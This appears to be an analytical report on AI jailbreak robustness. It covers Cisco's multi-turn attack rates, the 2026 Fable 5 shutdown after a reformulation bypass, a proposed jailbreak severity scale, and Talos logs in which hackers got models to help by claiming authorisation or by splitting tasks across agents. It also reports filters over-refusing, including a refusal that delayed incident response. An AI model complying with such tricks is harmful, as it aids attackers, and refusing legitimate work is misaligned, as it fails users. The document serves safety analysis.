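*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the networking company Cisco, tested whether a model's resistance to single prompts predicts its resistance to attacks within conversations. It covered 15 closed models from five developers. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks within conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the filters of a finished product. The table shows the attack success rates for nine of the models, from the most to the least resistant to single prompts.

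| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
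| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-prompt results don't reliably predict how models hold up in conversations. That seems right for the models that failed on 18% or more of single prompts, whose failure rates in conversations ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%. Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversations.

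Their conclusion is slightly overstated for the stronger models. Every model with a single-prompt rate below 5% stayed below 25% in conversations, including all five Claude models, which ranged from 11.2% to 16.2%. Across the nine models in the table, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Adding the other four Claude models, which did well on both tests, would raise the correlation. A very good single-prompt result is therefore moderately reassuring about conversations, but a poor one is not much help in predicting how a model will do in them.

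The differences in the last column don't isolate the effect of conversation, because the single prompts and the conversations came from different collections, with different subjects and tactics. The researchers also chose many of the prompts for their difficulty. Single prompts worked best on subjects that included hate speech and profanity, while murder and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions were among the subjects with high rates in conversations. The Nova models' strange results might come from the choice of prompts and conversations, or from a tendency to lose track of a task spread over several turns, as models did in Laban and Hayashi's tests with harmless tasks. GPT-5.4's low rate on Cisco's single prompts also doesn't show how it would respond to one of the successful conversations merged into a single message.

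In one comparison that held almost everything else constant, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% in conversations and from 34.2% to 24.0% on single prompts. Reasoning does not always protect a model, but here this setting, which users may never see, mattered more than most of the differences between companies.

Press coverage made the findings sound more alarming. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report in July that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline added that success rates "hit 88%". That matches the figure in Cisco's May report for Grok with reasoning off, averaged over many kinds of harm. The highest conversation rates in that report for the makers of the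 three chatbots were lower: 24.7% for OpenAI's models, 16.2% for Anthropic's and 73.4% for Google's.

### Open-weight models

Safeguards on models that people can download show little sign of becoming harder to bypass. UK AISI found that someone with the weights can, with little effort, remove a model's learned refusals and switch off any separate monitors. The developer can't fix a jailbreak afterwards because it doesn't host the downloaded copies. In the institute's tests, bypassing the safeguards on open-weight models took about as long as on the less well-defended closed models.

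Even a user who leaves the safety training in place may get past it easily. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an earlier Cisco study, from November 2025, found open-weight models two to ten times as vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation as to single prompts. Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported for the BBC that the security company Mindgard had bypassed the safeguards of two Kimi models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once jailbroken, the model would discuss any topic and volunteer other harmful ideas. Moonshot said it was in discussion with Mindgard and reviewing the findings. The review could improve safeguards on Moonshot's own service and in later models, but not in copies people have already downloaded.

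Weak protection in open models also limits what strong protection in closed ones can achieve. UK AISI estimated that in 2025 the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Even if a closed model's safeguards perfectly protect a dangerous ability, an attacker may have to wait less than a year for an open model that can do the same. The institute still considers this delay valuable, because governments and companies can use it to prepare. But a safeguard that takes 280 hours to bypass gives less protection if a slightly older open model will answer the same question without a jailbreak.

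### Why fixed tests go stale

Much of the evidence for rising robustness comes from fixed sets of prompts, which become less informative as models start to pass nearly all of them. If one model fails on 0.5% of prompts and another on 0.1%, then on a test of 200 prompts the first would fail once on average and the second usually not at all, so the test could hardly detect the five-fold difference. Developers may also train on the published prompts, deliberately or because copies end up in the training data, and a good score then shows only that the model has learned to refuse those prompts.

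OpenAI's reports show how quickly this happens. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted its jailbreak test from StrongREJECT but removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. By GPT-6 Astra, it had dropped two prompt-injection tests for similar reasons, including the one on which GPT-5.1 had scored only 0.423.

Removing easy examples makes a test more informative, but its scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, it responds safely to 98%. If a developer then removes 900 prompts that every model passes, the same model responds safely to 80% of those that remain. Someone who compared the two percentages might think the model had become ten times as likely to fail.

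Rising scores on a fixed test may not reflect better safeguards. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety tests, including fixed jailbreak tests, closely track models' general ability, while resistance to adaptive attacks tracks it much less closely. UK AISI found a weak correlation between capability and robustness, which is consistent with that analysis.

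Renewable benchmarks are meant to solve the problem by making the prompts easy to replace. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) started with 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used fixed test. They ran existing automated attacks on four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of jailbreaks, kept those that had worked best, and gave the same final set to every model being compared. When the set becomes outdated, a developer can rerun the process with newer attacks and models, which takes little human work.

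The researchers judged each benchmark partly by its average success rate across ten models that were not used to build it. They also counted how many of the 45 possible pairs of models it separated, meaning that the two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Benchmark | Average success rate | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 of 45 |
| WildJailbreak | 63.2% | 39 of 45 |
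| New set, chosen for success alone | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |
| New set, best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |
| New set, chosen at random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 |

The rise from 18.4% to 81.8% overstates the improvement because it compares HarmBench's plain requests with jailbreak prompts. WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because it also consists of jailbreaks. The prompts with the highest success rate were also the worst for telling models apart, since a prompt that defeats every model doesn't show how they differ. The set with the best prompts for each request looks more useful for ranking models, though it did no better than WildJailbreak.

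Renewing a test also makes it harder to measure change over time. If a model scores 90% on this year's edition and its predecessor scored 90% on last year's, the newer model may be more robust because it faced newer attacks, but testers can't tell from the scores alone. They would have to run both models on both editions. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol only tries attacks designed for the older models on the newer one. Testers would also need to design attacks against Astra with the same effort and try them on Sol. If Sol resisted many of the attacks that worked on Astra, some of the apparent progress would be a change in which attacks work.

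## How much should a single bypass count?

In June 2026 a single reported bypass led the US government to restrict one of the world's most capable AI models, and Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone. The government, the company and an outside security expert who had read the report disagreed about whether the bypass was an emergency, a minor fault or no fault.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

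Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. Fable was for the public, so Anthropic added filters meant to block its most dangerous cyber abilities. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, those filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's.

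A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Hall names Pliny's claim as the immediate cause of the shutdown. Both Anthropic and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) trace the shutdown instead to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

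The Amazon team found that Fable would accept a task in one form after refusing it in another. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials.

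On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that day. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

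Technical talks in Washington reached an impasse the following Tuesday. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the White House science office among the participants in technical discussions. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

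### The officials' case

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a public post, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the guardrails separated a consumer product from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.

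This argument doesn't depend on how dangerous the Amazon team's results were. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public, and then released one behind filters. If the filters were all that kept those abilities from the public, a gap that outsiders found within days suggested that there were others, and the next person to find one might not report it. Officials also had to decide before anyone had established how far the technique would go. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

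Fable had other defences, but officials had some reason to concentrate on the filters, because safety training had done little against skilled testers and log reviews happen only after the model has answered.

Their position is harder to defend if it means that any bypass justifies withdrawing a model. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts say there is no known way to build such guardrails, and some theorists argue that there never will be. When the government eventually lifted the controls, Anthropic was still saying that complete resistance was probably impossible.

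One official gave Axios a narrower reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that other companies' models did not exceed the level of ability that Mythos had set. On this view, a bypass matters because of the abilities it gives access to. Anthropic accepts that principle, so the disagreement is about whether the Amazon technique gave access to anything that other models lacked.

The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concern that a Chinese group had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The shutdown is therefore an unreliable guide to how the government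 would treat a similar bypass in another company's model.

The two sides also disagreed about who had accepted the risk. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely. But it also says that the government, which had helped test the safeguards, explicitly approved the release.

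### Anthropic's case

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could discover them without a bypass. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were grounds for a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

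Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified. For the one piece of exploit code, Anthropic tried eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

These comparisons are good evidence that the Amazon team's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code with deliberately planted flaws. If weaker models can find all the flaws in a test, the test can't show whether the bypass also gives access to Fable's ability to find harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique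 to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the examples in the report.

The argument that other models can do the same is also uncomfortable. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to lock up a machine with ransomware. His account supports Anthropic's claim that a narrow bypass of Fable added little to the danger, but only because the danger was already considerable.

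### The case that it was not a bypass

Moussouris founded Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling reports of software flaws, and created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes to pay people who find such flaws. Anthropic asked for her opinion of the Amazon report. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic is not paying her and calls the behaviour "the model working as intended".

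Her full argument is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Defenders spend their days finding flaws, fixing them and checking the fixes, and she thinks this is where an AI model can help them most. A filter that blocked the behaviour in the report would make Fable worse at that work. Attackers could still use foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expects to match Fable and Mythos within months.

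Moussouris had seen a similar mistake before. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report software flaws or respond to break-ins. She served in the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the rules and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

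Moussouris's argument that blocking harms defence is strong, but it also gives some support to the officials' worry. If ordinary defensive work draws on all of a model's skill, an exceptionally skilled model will find exceptionally dangerous flaws while doing it. An attacker could make a request that reads exactly like a defender's. It is reasonable to think that defenders gain more from this than attackers do. But if she is right that no filter can remove the ability without harming defence, filters can't keep it from attackers while leaving defenders its full benefit.

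### The safety margin

Anthropic addresses this problem with what it calls a safety margin. It sets Fable's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

Suppose a filter rates the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and requests are harmful if their correct rating is above 70. A jailbreak lowers every rating by 20 points. If the filter blocks only ratings above 70, the jailbreak lets through harmful requests with correct ratings up to 90. If the filter blocks ratings above 40, the jailbreak lets through only requests with correct ratings up to 60, none of which are harmful. However, when no jailbreak is used, this lower threshold also blocks every harmless request rated between 40 and 70.

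In this picture, a stronger jailbreak that took 40 points off each rating would let through requests that deserve ratings of up to 80, including some harmful ones. Anthropic similarly classes a jailbreak as minor if it gets only into the margin or slightly beyond, narrow but harmful if it unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. It classed every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor.

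A margin works best against prompts that make a request look somewhat safer. It does much less against a disguise that hides the subject altogether, as a structured prompt that the filter can't read can do. A request that deserves a rating of 95 might then get a 5, and honest users wouldn't tolerate a margin wide enough to catch that.

In July Anthropic published a more detailed list of what Fable's cyber filters should block and allow. They should block clearly criminal work, such as making ransomware, and riskier professional work, such as developing exploits. They should allow debugging, other everyday tasks and much low-risk security work, though the margin still blocks a large fraction of that security work. In vulnerability research, Fable may help to find flaws that widely available models can already find, but the filters should stop it from finding flaws that those models would miss.

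That rule follows from Anthropic's view of the risk, but it must be very hard for a filter to apply. It is often unclear how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the same request could uncover an easy flaw in one program and a rare one in another. The rule also fits only part of the Amazon report. Vulnerabilities that weaker models could find belong in the low-risk group, as Anthropic says. The exploit code is harder to place there because, according to the July list, Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic calls even that result minor because every model it tested could write the same code.

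The margin's harms go beyond annoyance. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a cloud-based model's refusal to analyse forensic data delayed the response. Anthropic lists incident response among the tasks that Fable's filters are not meant to block, but acknowledges that the margin will sometimes block such tasks.

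A company can also change the margin whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company loosened Fable's biology filters in August by narrowing the margin. A jailbreak that would have reached only harmless material at launch might therefore reach something worse after the change.

### Whether the repair fixed the weakness

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the model may give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

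Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The extra false positives support her second prediction. After Fable returned, she titled a post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

Whether she was right about the first part depends on what counted as the weakness. If it was one technique, Anthropic has almost entirely fixed it. But the Amazon team had found that Fable's safeguards treated the same task differently when it was presented in two forms, which is a more general weakness. The 99% figure covers only the known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would catch the same task in other forms.

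The rise in false positives is weak evidence that the fix covers more than one wording, because a classifier that had only memorised the reported prompts would be unlikely to interrupt other people's debugging. Anthropic also says it targeted the behaviour, which is the right approach for catching new variants. But the more of that behaviour the classifier covers, the more ordinary programming it is likely to interrupt.

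Requests that the new classifier blocks are passed to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user might still get much the same answer. The repair would make little sense if the vulnerabilities in the report had themselves been dangerous, but it is reasonable as a way to withhold Fable's additional skill in case the technique would have worked on harder problems.

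Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the government praised safeguards whose failure had led another part to restrict the model. The two judgements are compatible, since a filter can be much harder to beat than other filters and still be bypassed. The contrast shows why a single bypass is hard to interpret without some measure of how serious it was.

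### A scale for severity

Anthropic proposed an early draft of such a measure in July 2026. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic has been developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the draft comes largely from companies that build leading models or sell access to them.

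The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. One of the four, capability gain, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 on this criterion if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

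Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works in a single prompt, or on the first or second try, scores high, while one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It is highest for a jailbreak that is already public, and 0 for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential.

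Two invented cases show how the criteria work. In the first, someone posts online a technique that gets a model to help with many forbidden tasks in a single message, but the help is no better than what free tools provide. In the second, a team spends four months on a technique that draws out expert help with many kinds of attack. This technique takes dozens of careful messages each time, and the team tells only the developer. The last column shows what would happen if someone later condensed the second technique into one prompt and published it.

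| Criterion | Public technique, ordinary help | Secret technique, expert help | Secret technique after it leaks as one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | High | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Highest | 0 | Highest |
| Outcome | CJS-0 | Two high scores and two low ones | High on every criterion |

The public technique is at the bottom of the scale because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. A simple count of jailbreaks, or an attack success rate, might have ranked it first. The secret technique becomes much more serious when it leaks, even though the model and the help it gives are unchanged.

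Once someone has found a long attack, condensing it into one prompt may not be very hard, judging by Ha and colleagues' results with merged conversations. Less complete answers might still lower the attacker's capability gain a little.

The scale makes a jailbreak's severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same behaviour today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for deciding which reports to deal with first, but it also makes a company's jailbreaks look less serious if its competitors' models have weak safeguards. If every model helped criminals equally, none of their jailbreaks would score above zero.

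Anthropic's account of the Amazon report implies a capability gain of zero, so by this method the bypass that took Fable offline would have started at CJS-0. That score may well be right, but it would depend on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself, using examples that could not show how much further the technique went. An independent tester would be better placed to score this criterion, particularly when the developer could lose its product.

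The draft does limit how far a developer can play down a finding. Assessors can raise the level that the four scores produce but can't lower it. They might raise it because one output was dangerous enough on its own, because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness, or because a fix is unlikely soon. Moussouris gave the difficulty of fixing the behaviour as a reason to leave it alone, but on this scale that difficulty could raise a jailbreak's severity rating.

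Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If the company was using this scale, that statement does not rule out a CJS-3 jailbreak, which would still be a serious failure.

### What real attackers needed

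Arguments about elaborate bypasses rest on the assumption that attackers need them. Cisco Talos, Cisco's group that tracks hackers, tested that assumption in August 2026 by studying the logs of people who appeared to be using AI for attacks. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs, and most of the models they used were closed. The logs came from computers running tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

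According to Talos, the user usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied without any way to check. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate trickery. In one case, a model objected to a bulk-email operation because the recipients had not agreed to hear from the sender. When the user claimed that the addresses came from his own former customers, the model dropped its objection, although other records in the same project contradicted the claim.

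Other users succeeded because the safeguards checked each request separately, so permitted answers could add up to a forbidden one. One group ran a largely automated hacking system in which no AI agent had the whole plan, so each agent's task looked innocent. Talos found that the group broke into a series of targets, mainly in South-East Asia, with little or no sign of resistance from the models.

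The models did not always comply. When one user asked for help attacking a company's systems, the model asked for evidence of authorisation and cited the law against unauthorised access. Another model wrote a man a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic, apparently using nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, and only then began to refuse his requests. A third user met refusals, switched to an uncensored model and carried on, so a stronger safeguard on the first model would have made little difference in that case.

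Talos can't say how often such claims work in general. Careful attackers are less likely to leave their logs exposed, and people whom a model refused at once may have left little to find. Some users may also have been telling the truth. One, whom Talos judged to be a legitimate researcher, had detailed rules from a real company's bug-bounty programme and produced more than 40 organised findings. Counting every accepted claim of permission as a bypass would include claims like his.

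Better recognition of structured prompts would not help with any of this, because the missing information is about the user. Anthropic makes the same point about high-risk security work, which can be professional or criminal depending on who does it and with whose authorisation. It plans to keep blocking such work on Fable until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Glasswing already limits access to Mythos by choosing its members in advance, which moves the risk from clever prompts to stolen accounts and badly chosen partners.

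The logs are less informative about the officials' fear in June. Talos found that skill largely determined what people could achieve with AI. Novices got crude tools they could barely maintain, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks. An expert who wanted an ability that only Fable had could not get it from a weaker uncensored model, so they would have a strong reason to look for a hole in Fable's filters. Even a narrow bypass could be valuable to that person if it covered the one task they couldn't do themselves.
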